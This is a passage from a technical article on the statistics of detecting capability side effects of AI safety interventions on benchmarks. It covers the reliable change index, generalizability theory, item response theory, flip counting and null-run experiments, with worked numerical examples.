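RC = (x₂ − x₁) / S_diff

They called the result the Reliable Change Index. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would be unlikely if the patient had not changed. In their example the measure has a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80, and a patient moves from 32.5 to 47.5:

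- SEM = 7.5 × √0.20 = 3.35
- S_diff = √2 × 3.35 = 4.74
- RC = 15 / 4.74 = 3.16

The change is reliable, as would be any change of more than 1.96 × 4.74 = 9.3 points. The same calculation gives a threshold of 4.4 points on the Stanford benchmark.

The index is still in use, though a later review, *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, describes continuing debates about details such as practice effects. Language models have no practice effects between sessions, and *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) has applied the index to versions of Llama and Qwen.

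The meaning of the index for a benchmark depends on the reliability coefficient used to compute it. A test-retest coefficient from repeated runs captures only prediction noise, so the conclusion applies only to the items on the test. With alpha, S_diff is the typical paired standard error for two models picked at random from the group, which makes the test too strict for a lightly edited model.

### Why a high coefficient can go with a poor test of change

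Suppose a benchmark has an alpha of 0.95 across a varied set of models whose scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. The SEM is 2.7 points, and the threshold for a reliable change is 7.4 points. Although this benchmark ranks models very well, a seven-point loss after safety training would not count as reliable unless the two versions are more alike than a random pair of models. If the training causes 40% as many flips as there are between a random pair, the threshold falls to about 4.7 points.

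The coefficient is high mainly because the models are so different. Zimmerman and Zumbo (2015), in *Resolving the Issue of How Reliability is Related to Statistical Power*, stress that reliability belongs to a population and has no meaning for one test-taker. They give the standard formula for moving from one population to another when the error variance stays the same:

ρ₂ = 1 − (σ_X1² / σ_X2²)(1 − ρ₁)

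Suppose the tester gives the imagined benchmark only to models of similar ability, whose scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. Its reliability drops to 1 − (144/16) × 0.05 = 0.55, although the items, the noise and the 7.4-point threshold are unchanged.

Williams and Zimmerman give an extreme example of this, in which six people have exactly the same true score of 100 and the errors are around a ten-billionth of a point. The test is almost perfectly precise, but its reliability is zero because the true scores don't differ.

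Something similar happens with real models. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) studied tests scored by an LLM judge. On one set of items chosen to separate models, differences between the tested systems accounted for 16.6% of total score variance, but only 1.9% when the systems were ten current frontier models. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the share fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%, so the size of the drop depends on the items.

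KR-20 can mislead about a judge in the same way. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a KR-20 of 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on a set of responses marked against a rubric, and 0.5231 for verdicts with no marking errors. The coefficient described the responses and the rubric, and gave almost no information about how well the judge marked.

For a before-and-after comparison, the SEM in points is more useful than a conventional reliability cut-off. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats a reliability above 0.7 as acceptable, and Anand uses 0.8. Either cut-off may be sensible for ranking a given population. Readers can calculate the SEM only if a paper reports the spread of scores alongside the reliability coefficient.

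### The reliability of a difference score

A researcher might give many models the same safety training and ask which lost the most capability. This compares the models' changes in score, D = X₂ − X₁, rather than the scores themselves, and the changes have their own reliability.

Assume that the scores before and after have the same variance σ² and the same reliability ρ, that they correlate at r, and that their errors are independent. The variance of the observed changes is

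Var(D) = σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r)

Each score contributes an error variance of σ²(1 − ρ), so the error variance of the change is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Subtracting this leaves 2σ²(ρ − r) for the true changes, and the reliability of the difference is

ρ_D = (ρ − r) / (1 − r)

If the reliabilities differ, their average replaces ρ. With a reliability of 0.95 both before and after and a correlation of 0.93, the reliability of the difference is 0.02/0.07, or about 0.29. On the imagined benchmark with a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard deviation would be 2.4 points for the true changes and 3.8 points for the noise.

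*Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* points out that good, stable measures are designed to correlate highly between the two occasions, which makes the reliability of the difference, ρ_D, small. But if safety training affected some models much more than others and the correlation fell to 0.70, ρ_D would be 0.83.

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for benchmarks. If an item happens to suit a model before training, it probably still suits the model afterwards. This shared error raises r but cancels when the tester subtracts the scores, so the formula understates the reliability of the change. If the errors before and after correlated at 0.5, the reliability of 0.29 in the example would become 0.64. Researchers need item-level results, preferably from several runs, to estimate this correlation.

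Even with a reliability coefficient of 0.29, difference scores carry some information about individual models. *The Utilization of Unreliable Difference Scores* (Lord, 1958) made this point about students by calculating how often judgments based on unreliable differences would be correct. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the model with the larger observed loss in a pair really lost more about 68% of the time. This is better than chance, but it is weak support for a claim that one model is more vulnerable to safety training than another.

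### Detecting an average shift

A benchmark can detect an average change across models even when it measures differences for individual models unreliably. Suppose safety training lowers the score of each of 20 models by exactly three points. The true changes don't vary, so the reliability of the difference is zero. But if the noise in each measured change has a standard deviation of 3.8 points and is independent across models, the average change has a standard error of 3.8/√20 = 0.85 points. The three-point loss is then 3.5 standard errors, and a significance test would detect it about 94% of the time.

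If the loss instead varies between models, with the same average of three points and a standard deviation of 2.4, the reliability of the difference rises from zero to 0.29, but the power falls to about 85% because the observed changes are more spread out. *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences* (Zimmerman, Williams and Zumbo, 1993) explains the general rule that power depends on the total variance of the observed scores, regardless of how much of it is true variance and how much is error. Zimmerman and Zumbo illustrate this with two invented tests that have reliabilities of 0.096 and 0.904 but the same observed variance of 8.2, and therefore the same power.

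Humphreys and Drasgow, in *Paradoxes, contradictions, and illusions*, objected that a powerful test of a difference requires reliable measurement. The two sides mostly disagree about what "reliable" means. Reducing measurement error raises both reliability and power if the true variance stays the same. But a high reliability coefficient can also come from large true differences between models, which don't help detect an average loss.

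A paired test on one model works the same way, with items in place of models. The change on any one item may be almost pure noise, as with a problem that the model solves on half of its attempts. Over 500 such items, a small shift in the average can still be clear, but the tester can't trust the list of items that flipped between right and wrong to show which skills the model lost.

### Generalizability theory: dividing up the error

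Classical test theory puts every source of error into the single term E. Generalizability theory divides that error among sources such as items, runs, prompts and judges, which it calls facets. A G-study estimates how much variance each facet contributes, and a D-study uses those estimates to predict the error of other designs, such as one with fewer items and more judges. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on LLM ratings, notes that agreement between runs supports conclusions only about the prompt and model that produced them.

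The theory also separates absolute error, which affects the level of a score, from relative error, which affects comparisons. The general difficulty of the items cancels out of relative error, as it does in any paired comparison, so only interactions matter, such as an item that is unusually hard for one model or a judge who is unusually lenient toward it.

The largest source of error varies between tests. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed 141 answers from the safety benchmark AILuminate, each marked by three LLM judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and judges' disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which uses an answer key instead of judges, about 80% of the variance came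 from differences between items. For the safety benchmark, Messing projects that using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%. Using five wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at a far higher cost.

These shares describe the error of one average score, so they overstate the error in a before-and-after comparison. On MMLU, the items' general difficulty cancels in the comparison, leaving mostly the interaction between items and models, which was 10.5% of the variance in Messing's analysis. A judge's general severity also cancels if the tester uses the same judge both times.

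Anand's work on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark with 80 items, deals with relative error. Nine LLM judges rated answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, three times each. (A system is a model with a particular prompt configuration.) For n_i items, n_j judges and n_r runs, the relative error variance of one system's score is

σ_δ² = σ_si²/n_i + σ_sj²/n_j + σ_sij²/(n_i n_j) + σ_e²/(n_i n_j n_r)

The next table applies this to 30 items, one judge and one run. The judge and run components follow from Anand's other results, though Anand does not state them directly.

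| Source | Variance component | Contribution to σ_δ² |
|---|---|---|
| System by item | 0.286 | 0.010 |
| System by judge | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| System by item by judge | 0.267 | 0.009 |
| Run | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| Total | | 0.052 |

Two systems differ significantly if the gap between their scores exceeds 1.96 × √(2 × 0.052), or 0.63 points. More than half of the error comes from the judge's particular reaction to each system, which extra items don't reduce. With all 80 items the threshold is 0.54 points, equivalent to almost one point on MT-Bench's own scale from 1 to 10. Ten runs instead of one would lower it only to about 0.53, and unlimited items to 0.47. Five judges with the original 30 items would lower it to about 0.37.

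Anand calls these thresholds minimum detectable differences, but the power to detect a true difference of that size is only 50%. With 80 items and one judge, 80% power requires a true difference of about 0.77 points.

The figures also depend on the judges and the instructions. Anand's panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. As the number of items grows, the reliability of a single judge's scores approaches 0.60 with the full panel but 0.80 with the six current models. Replacing Anand's generic instructions with MT-Bench's own template, scale and reference answers lowered the 30-item threshold from 0.61 to 0.56 on matched material.

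For safety interventions, the most important assumption is that the two systems are independent draws from the population of systems, which two versions of one model are not. A judge that scores the original's style highly will probably do the same for the edited version, so that part of the error cancels. The true threshold for a light edit should therefore be lower than 0.54, though Anand's data don't show by how much. But the error may not cancel if the intervention changes the model's style. If safety training adds warnings to every answer, one judge may reward them and another may mark them down, so the measured side effect will depend on the judge.

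Asking judges to pick the better of two answers, instead of giving a score, reduced this disagreement considerably. In a smaller experiment with 11 systems, Anand found that the ceiling for a single judge rose to 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so a tester who compares the original and the safety-trained model this way has to show each pair in both orders.

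## Theory: estimating ability with item response theory

A percentage score depends on both the model's ability and the difficulty of the items. The same model may get 60% on one benchmark and 36% on a harder one. Item response theory (IRT) separates ability from difficulty by placing models and items on a single scale. Jo and Wilson note that it underlies adaptive exams such as the SAT. After a safety intervention, evaluators can check whether the model's position on that scale moved by more than the error in estimating it.

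### The one- and two-parameter models

The simplest version is the Rasch model, or one-parameter logistic model. The test-taker has an ability θ, the item has a difficulty b, and the probability of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When a model's ability θ equals an item's difficulty b, the model has a 50% probability of answering correctly. The scale is in logits because θ − b is the logarithm of the odds of success. A model one logit above an item's difficulty gets it right 73% of the time, and a model two logits above does so 88% of the time.

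The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the probability rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Suppose an intervention lowers a model's ability from 1.0 to 0.5. The effect on four invented items would be:

| Item | Difficulty b | Discrimination a | P before | P after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, easy | −1 | 1 | 88% | 82% | −6 points |
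| B, matched | 1 | 1 | 50% | 38% | −12 points |
| C, matched and steep | 1 | 2 | 50% | 27% | −23 points |
| D, very hard | 4 | 1 | 5% | 3% | −2 points |

Item D hardly registers the loss because the model nearly always failed it anyway. Item C registers it most.

On multiple-choice tests, even a weak model gets some items right by guessing. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to add a third parameter, c, that sets a minimum probability of a correct answer, about 0.25 for four options. A fourth parameter can set a maximum probability below 1.

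The choice between these models matters for a before-and-after comparison. Under the Rasch model, the ability estimate for a given test depends only on the number of right answers. Two versions of an AI model that take the same test and get the same number of items right receive the same θ, even if they got different items right. The Rasch estimate is therefore the percentage score on a stretched scale. Truong and Koyejo describe a long dispute in which followers of Georg Rasch, who developed the model, discard items that don't fit it, while other psychometricians prefer to model the differences in discrimination.

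For language models, the evidence supports letting discrimination vary between items, which the Rasch model does not allow. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted IRT models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,067 items. Discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight. Adding a guessing parameter improved the fit on only one benchmark, and only by the more lenient of two criteria. The language models wrote free-text answers, though, so guessing may matter more on a multiple-choice test such as GPQA Diamond.

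### Calibrating the items, then scoring the two versions

Testers estimate the item parameters from a table with one row per model and one column per item:

1. They collect answers to every item from many models. An item that nearly all of them get right is easy. An item that strong models get right and weak ones get wrong discriminates well.
2. They search for the parameters that make the observed table most probable. Abilities and item parameters are both unknown, so Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, alternate between them. They update the abilities while holding the items fixed, then update the items while holding the abilities fixed, and repeat until the estimates settle.
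3. They freeze the item parameters and give the items to the original and the modified model. Each version's estimate is the θ at which the expected results match the observed ones.

For the Rasch model, matching means that the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. For the 2PL, each item counts in proportion to its discrimination. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rule is

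Σ a_j P_j(θ) = Σ a_j y_j

Freezing the parameters is necessary because the scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every discrimination. By convention, the calibration models have a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A tester who recalibrated the items after the intervention could get values of θ from before and after the intervention that are on different scales. Units also differ between papers. Takayama and Shimizu include a constant of 1.702 in their formula, so a discrimination of 1 in their paper corresponds to 1.7 in the formula above.

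*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) calibrated seven benchmarks on 114 models, then held the item parameters fixed and re-estimated each model's ability on each part of the benchmarks. Reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, did better than their own averages at judging preferences and worse on factual questions, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 logits. The same calculation can test for side effects by comparing two versions of a model instead of two parts of a benchmark.

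### Fisher information and the standard error of θ

For the Rasch model, the standard error follows from the matching rule. Suppose luck changes the number of right answers by d. To match it, the estimate of θ has to move by d divided by the slope of the expected number right. The logistic curve has slope P(1 − P), so the expected number right has slope

I = Σ P_j(1 − P_j)

The variance of the number right is also Σ P_j(1 − P_j), which makes its standard deviation √I. The standard error of the ability estimate is therefore

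SE(θ) = √I / I = 1/√I

I is the Fisher information. Its general definition is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the observed answers. For the 2PL that slope is Σ a_j(y_j − P_j), which gives

I = Σ a_j² P_j(1 − P_j)

In the example above, with θ at 1.0, item A contributes 0.10, item B 0.25, item C 1.00 and item D 0.05. One item like C contributes as much as four like B or about 22 like D. Adding up the contributions assumes local independence, meaning that once θ is known, success on one item does not help predict success on another.

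P(1 − P) has a maximum of 1/4, when the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A Rasch test of n items that all match the model's ability therefore has I = n/4 and a standard error of 2/√n. The last three columns below treat the estimates from before and after the intervention as independent.

| Matched items | Standard error of θ | Smallest significant difference | Minimum detectable effect | Same, in percentage points |
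|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.37 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 35 |
| 198 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 14 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 9 |

Apart from rounding, the last column repeats what the unpaired formula for percentages gives at 50% accuracy.

These are best cases under the Rasch model. If a language model can guess among four options, a matched item's information falls from 0.25 to 0.15, and the standard error for 198 items rises from 0.14 to 0.18. Items that are too easy carry even less information. If a model has a 92% chance of answering each of the 500 items in MATH500 correctly, each item carries 0.074 units of information, and the benchmark is only as precise as 147 matched items. A given loss of ability also lowers a high score by fewer points, so MATH500 is less sensitive than it looked in percentage points. Losing half a logit lowers a score of 92% by 4.5 points and a score of 50% by 12.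 *Lost in Benchmarks?*, an IRT-based critique of popular benchmarks, raises the related concern that they separate the top models poorly.

### Testing a difference in θ

Like the Reliable Change Index, the test divides the change by its standard error:

z = (θ_after − θ_before) / √(SE_before² + SE_after²)

Huang and colleagues reported that s1.1-32B dropped from 12 to 9 right answers on AIME 2024. If all 30 problems are equally hard and their difficulty is set to zero on the scale, the ability estimates are ln(12/18) = −0.41 and ln(9/21) = −0.85. The loss is 0.44 logits with a standard error of 0.55, so z is 0.81 and the p-value is 42%. Comparing the percentages gave a p-value of 41%.

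A more serious problem is that IRT treats everything θ doesn't explain as chance, including lasting quirks such as whether the model can recall a particular theorem. The modified version keeps most of those quirks, so the errors in the two ability estimates largely cancel in the difference between them. In the invented example, the model fell from 118 to 108 right answers on the 198 items of GPQA Diamond. If all items are equally difficult, its estimated ability falls by 0.21 logits, with a standard error of 0.20 and a p-value of 0.31, the same as in the unpaired test of its scores. That standard error treats the two estimates as independent, which implies that about 97 items should flip between right and wrong, but only 22 did.

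Counting flips, the items that only one version answers correctly, fixes this. For a small change in a Rasch test, the change in θ is about the change in the number right divided by the test information I, and its standard error is about √(flips)/I. Here the standard error is √22/48.4, or 0.10 logits, which gives a z of 2.1 and a p-value of 0.03, in line with McNemar's original approximation. For the 2PL, a tester can resample the items many times, keeping both versions' answers to each item together, and re-estimate the difference in θ each time.

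Multiplying a change in θ by the average slope of the items' curves, which is the average of a_j P_j(1 − P_j), converts it to percentage points. For the invented model, 0.21 × 0.244 ≈ 0.05, which matches its loss of 5 points. Papers that report θ should include this conversion, since few readers have an intuitive sense of how large a fifth of a logit is.

### What IRT adds

The 2PL gains precision by giving more weight to informative items. If half the items have a discrimination of 0.5 and half 1.5, and the model is equally likely to answer every item correctly, weighting increases the information by 25%, as much as making the benchmark 25% longer would. If all the items have the same discrimination, weighting adds no information. Doubling every discrimination halves the standard error of θ but also doubles the percentage points per logit.

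However, the weights reflect which items separate strong models from weak ones in the calibration group, and an intervention might damage performance on other items. Takayama and Shimizu calibrated MMLU on more than 6,500 model entries, mostly from a public leaderboard of open models, and fitted each subject separately. Of the 270 high school mathematics items, 121 received a discrimination of zero, probably in part because the subject was too hard for most of those models. If safety training made a strong model fail all 121, its estimated ability in the subject would not change. A tester should therefore report the plain score next to θ and investigate any discrepancy between them.

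IRT can also compare scores from different item sets. In the Rasch model, the odds of success for two models differ by the same factor on every item, so any set of calibrated items should give the same gap in ability. This is useful when a benchmark has grown between the two tests. Truong and Koyejo cite LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark where older models answered 713 or 880 problems and newer ones 1,055. In the simulations of *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), simple averages ranked models wrongly when they had answered items of unequal difficulty, and IRT recovered the right order. The simulated answers came from a 2PL, so the result shows how well IRT works when its assumptions hold. Using different items also loses the benefit of pairing.

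The third use is adaptive testing. After each answer, a program updates the ability estimate, then picks the unused item with the most information at that estimate. It stops after a fixed number of items or once the estimate is precise enough. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that, on three of their eight benchmarks, estimates of the full score had 18% to 34% less error with ten adaptive items than with ten random ones. The advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% at 25 items. At 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

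Estimating the approximate scores of a varied group of models is much easier than detecting a side effect. Truong and Koyejo list a standard error of 0.3 as a common stopping point for adaptive tests, which takes about 45 Rasch items matched to the model's ability. Two such tests, treated as independent, have a minimum detectable effect of 1.2 logits, or 29 percentage points. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a 40-item test to detect models that a prompt had made more cautious, and the shifts it was good at detecting had a median of 1.7 logits. Adaptive tests also choose different items for the two versions unless the tester gives the modified model the same items as the original. They keep reusing the best items, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on work-sample tests, warns that an item in circulation no longer measures what it did.

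IRT cannot add information that the items do not contain. If a model answers 30 Rasch items once each, and their difficulty matches its ability, the standard error of its ability estimate is 0.37 logits, however many models were used to calibrate the items. More discriminating items would give a smaller standard error, but using IRT does not make the items more discriminating.

### Objections to IRT for language models

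AI benchmarks have many items but few models to serve as test-takers, while human tests often have thousands of test-takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. Classical estimation methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites their warning that 30 models are too few to recover item parameters well. Adding items does not help with this, and repeated runs of the same model do not count as additional models. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, errors in item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of models, and errors in ability shrank with the square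 root of the number of items.

Steep items are the most likely to mislead, because an item that happens to divide a small group of models perfectly looks infinitely discriminating. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, picked the 25 steepest items in one half and checked them in the other. On the benchmark AdvBench, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. If every item shrank by that much, the true standard error of θ would be 3.6 times the reported one. Pulling extreme values towards the average during fitting raised the discrimination kept to 68%. With that much shrinkage in every item, the true standard error would still be about 1.5 times the reported one.

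Testers can simulate answers from their fitted model and check whether they recover its parameters, as Jiang and colleagues recommend. Errors in the parameters also do less harm when the versions from before and after the intervention answer the same items. Both versions then share the same item weights, so if the intervention changed nothing, the estimated difference still averages zero, and bad weights only make the estimate less precise. If the versions answer different items and the second set is harder than its parameters imply, the error looks like a loss of ability.

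**Models that are too similar.** The usual calculations treat the calibration models as independent, but many open models are retrained copies of a few originals. A hundred models derived from the same original can make its particular weaknesses look like properties of the items. In Takayama and Shimizu's data, models derived from Mistral formed a separate band, with different average scores from other models of the same estimated ability. Land and Bikel limited the problem by choosing models so that the correlation between any two models' right and wrong answers was below 0.8. This makes the calibration more trustworthy but leaves fewer models to calibrate with.

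A single θ makes sense only if one ability explains most of the pattern of answers. Takayama and Shimizu found that the main dimension accounted for 64% of the variation in high school psychology but only 26% in abstract algebra and 21% in high school mathematics. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to describe their eight safety benchmarks, and one of those benchmarks correlated negatively with others in its group. Estimating a separate θ for each ability solves this problem but makes each estimate less precise. For example, splitting 198 matched items into three groups of 66 raises the standard error from 0.14 to 0.25 for each group. Separate estimates may still be worthwhile for safety interventions, because a loss in one subject may not show in an overall estimate.

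Items that come in clusters violate local independence. DROP, for example, has several questions about each passage, and Miller's correction for this clustering tripled the standard error. An IRT standard error that ignored the passages could be too small by a similar factor. To correct for this, a tester can resample whole passages, or treat each passage as one item scored from 0 to the number of its questions. Either approach makes the standard error more accurate, but neither adds information about the model's ability.

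IRT can help find items with wrong answer keys, on which able models lose the mark and weak ones may gain it. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once assuming that a very strong model would always match the key and once assuming that it never would, and flagged the items that the second assumption explained better. GPT-5.4 classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as mislabelled. By the same check, counting how often the ten best models disagreed with the key did almost as well, at 91.5%. Truong and Koyejo report that human experts confirmed errors in up to 42 of the 50 items that a related method found most suspicious. Some of those errors came from marking programs, including one that rejected "$7.00" where the key had "7". An intervention that changes how a model formats its answers could turn such a fault into an apparent side effect.

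A tester who freezes the item parameters assumes that each item is as hard for the modified model as for any other model of the same ability. If safety training makes a model refuse chemistry questions, those items become harder for it alone, and its estimated θ falls even if its knowledge of chemistry is intact. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning and test for it. Jo and Wilson also show that if a benchmark's items share a style of phrasing that suits one model, no amount of data on those items can separate the model's ability from the effect of the style. They propose an adaptive test that includes random rewordings. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues accept that every new setting needs its own calibration. Before relying on frozen parameters, a tester can at least estimate the change in θ separately for several groups of items and check that the estimates agree.

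### Answer probabilities instead of right and wrong

Marking answers only as right or wrong discards some of the information in a language model's output. On a multiple-choice item, a model that answers without reasoning first assigns a probability to each option. If the probability of the right option falls from 95% to 55%, the mark stays the same even though the model has become much less confident.

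Takayama and Shimizu use these probabilities directly in the 2PL, replacing y in the matching rule with q, the probability of the right option. Estimates become more precise because q never varies more than a right-or-wrong mark with the same average, and usually varies less. The ordinary information formula assumes right-or-wrong marks, so the standard errors come from the observed scatter of the answers around the fitted curves.

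In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, calibration started with 100 models that had right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong answers. Adding right-or-wrong models to a group with probabilities made the calibration worse at first, because the method gave the noisier data equal weight. The size of these gains depends on how much the simulated probabilities varied, which the researchers chose rather than measured from real models.

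Their MMLU data show the risk of switching formats between the two tests. For 22 models, they had probabilities from one leaderboard and right-or-wrong marks from another, and the marks tended to give higher ability estimates. When they converted the probabilities into marks by scoring each model's most probable option, the average scores came much closer together. This scoring turns a 60% chance of choosing the right option into a certain success, as a temperature of zero does. A tester who used probabilities before safety training and marks afterwards could therefore mistake the effect of the scoring change for a side benefit of the training.

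Even with the same format both times, probabilities and marks measure different things. Safety training that makes a model less confident without changing its preferred answers would lower θ estimated from probabilities but not θ estimated from marks. Some commercial models also do not provide probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no single probability for its final answer. Takayama and Shimizu's method also accepts counts, such as four right answers in five attempts, so repeated runs can provide a fraction for those models.

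## Experiments in which nothing should have changed

Formulas for noise assume conditions, such as independent items, that may not hold for a particular benchmark and computer system. In a null run, the tester measures the noise directly by evaluating the same model twice, so that the true difference is zero, and recording how far the scores move. If an intervention moves the scores no further than that, there is no evidence of a side effect. But a test too crude to detect any change would also find no difference in a null run, so a good design adds a positive control, which is a change already known to do harm.

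### Rerunning an unchanged model on 25,000 items

Kübler and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 25,282 items from six benchmarks. They tested it again in four ways that in theory change nothing: repeating the same command, switching software, using one processor instead of eight, and using a different type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The losses and gains almost cancelled out, so the overall score moved by at most 0.14 points.

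The team also tested quantized versions, which store the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. The table shows some of the results. Its last three columns contain p-values from three ways of combining the benchmarks.

| Version | Items flipped | Change in score (points) | Pooled | Largest drop | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same command again | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
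| Different software | 2.8% | +0.08 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| One processor | 2.4% | +0.01 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Different processor type | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 8-bit throughout (FP8) | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 8-bit weights only | 4.5% | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 8-bit cache | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
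| 8-bit cache, 70B model | 4.2% | −0.29 | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

(The cache is the model's stored record of the text so far. The last row is a larger model, Llama-3.3 70B, tested on 20,282 items.)

The FP8 version and the 8-bit cache version flipped almost the same share of items. In the FP8 version, 1,095 of the flips were losses and 1,106 were gains, so there was no sign of damage. In the 8-bit cache version, 1,241 were losses and 1,042 were gains, a clear net loss. A high flip rate therefore doesn't show that a model has become worse.

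The evidence for the 0.79-point loss is strong. An unpaired test of the same two scores gives a one-sided p-value of only about 0.04. The paper also presents the 0.3-point loss in the larger model as a confident detection, which seems too generous. The team tested 13 modified versions and flagged a version if any of its three p-values was below 5%, so an unchanged version could have up to a 15% chance of being flagged. One or two false alarms among the 13 would not be surprising, and the smallest p-value for the version with the 0.3-point loss is 0.025.

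The flips in the null runs were also concentrated in one benchmark. Of the 331 flips in the plain rerun, 328 came from the 5,000 problems in MATH, probably because MATH requires long written solutions. None came from the 12,032 problems in MMLU-Pro. The noise measured on one benchmark is therefore a poor estimate of the noise on another. Scores on small benchmarks also changed more than the total score. Switching software lowered the score on IFEval, a 541-item test of following instructions, by 0.9 points.

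### Three ways to combine benchmarks

Safety papers usually report several benchmarks, and testing each one separately multiplies the false alarms. Kübler and colleagues instead combine them in a single test, and offer three versions:

- **The pooled test** adds up the losses and gains from all the benchmarks and applies McNemar's exact test to the totals. It has the most power when the damage is spread across benchmarks. If only one is affected, the flips on the others dilute the evidence.
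- **The largest-drop test** calculates (losses − gains)/√flips for each benchmark and takes the highest value. A program then replaces every flip with a fair coin toss, many times over. The p-value is the share of simulations in which the highest value is at least as large as the observed one. This test works best when the damage is confined to one benchmark.
- **Fisher's method** calculates a p-value for each benchmark, adds up −2 ln p, and compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per benchmark. Several weak signs of damage can then add up to a strong one. In the paper's simulations, it was a good compromise in both situations.

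The tests disagree about the version with 8-bit weights. On GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, it had 17 losses and 4 gains, which gives 13/√21 = 2.8. On MMLU-Pro it gained a net 25 items. The pooled test combines these results and doesn't flag the version, but the other two tests do. Safety training that makes a model refuse chemistry questions could produce the same pattern, so the largest-drop test or Fisher's method is probably the better default for safety interventions. Both depend on how the tester divides the items into benchmarks, so the tester should fix that division in advance.

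Null runs can also reduce the compute needed for testing. Kübler and colleagues ran the unmodified model ten times on MMLU-Pro with a little randomness and found 5,604 items whose result never changed. The remaining items included 86% to 89% of the flips in two quantized versions. Dropping stable items is risky when testing safety interventions, because a model that starts refusing questions may fail items it used to get right every time.

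Counting repeated answers to the same item as separate items would make any small net loss look significant once there were enough repeats. Kübler and colleagues instead average each model's answers to each item, then randomly swap the two models' averages item by item to see how often chance gives an equally large drop. They used this method on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, with 24 answers per item. In the null run, the model's average score on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 changed by one point.

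### Single runs on small tests

With one answer per problem, the noise on a 30-problem exam is much larger. Hochlehnert and colleagues give the standard deviation over 20 runs of each model as 5 to 15 points. Fifteen points is too high for a standard deviation on AIME 2024, where the maximum is √(0.25/30) = 9.1 points, for a model with a 50% chance on every problem. The paper's results table mostly shows standard deviations of 2 to 9 points on AIME 2024, from ten runs per model, and less than 2 on MATH500, from three. The 15 points are probably the gap between high and low runs.

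The paper uses this noise to judge published claims of progress. The OpenRS developers had reported that reinforcement learning raised their models' scores on several mathematics tests by 10 to 15 points. In the ten-run replication on AIME 2024, the three OpenRS models averaged between 28.9% and 31.3%, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from.

One of the paper's charts, however, compares the average gains of retrained models with the spread of single runs of the original model. This comparison is too strict, because an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. The retrained model STILL-3 averaged 34.7% on AIME 2024, a gain of 6 points with a standard error of about 2.3. The paper counts this as no significant improvement, but a gain of 2.6 standard errors is unlikely to be due to random variation in the answers. On AIME 2025 the gain was only 1.7 points,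 so the improvement may be specific to the 2024 problems.

### A frozen copy in the same experiment

A null run should go through the same steps as the experiment it checks. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied models that train on their own answers, and counted the problems each model gained and lost. As a control, they ran the same evaluation on a frozen copy of the model, Qwen3-8B, without this training.

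With one answer per problem at temperature zero, the frozen copy appeared to lose the ability to solve 9 of 200 problems and gain it on 6 others. On one of the 9, its success rate over 128 answers was 89.8% both times. Most such flips between right and wrong came from how the server batches requests. When the team sent the problems one at a time, the number of flips fell from 16 to 4.

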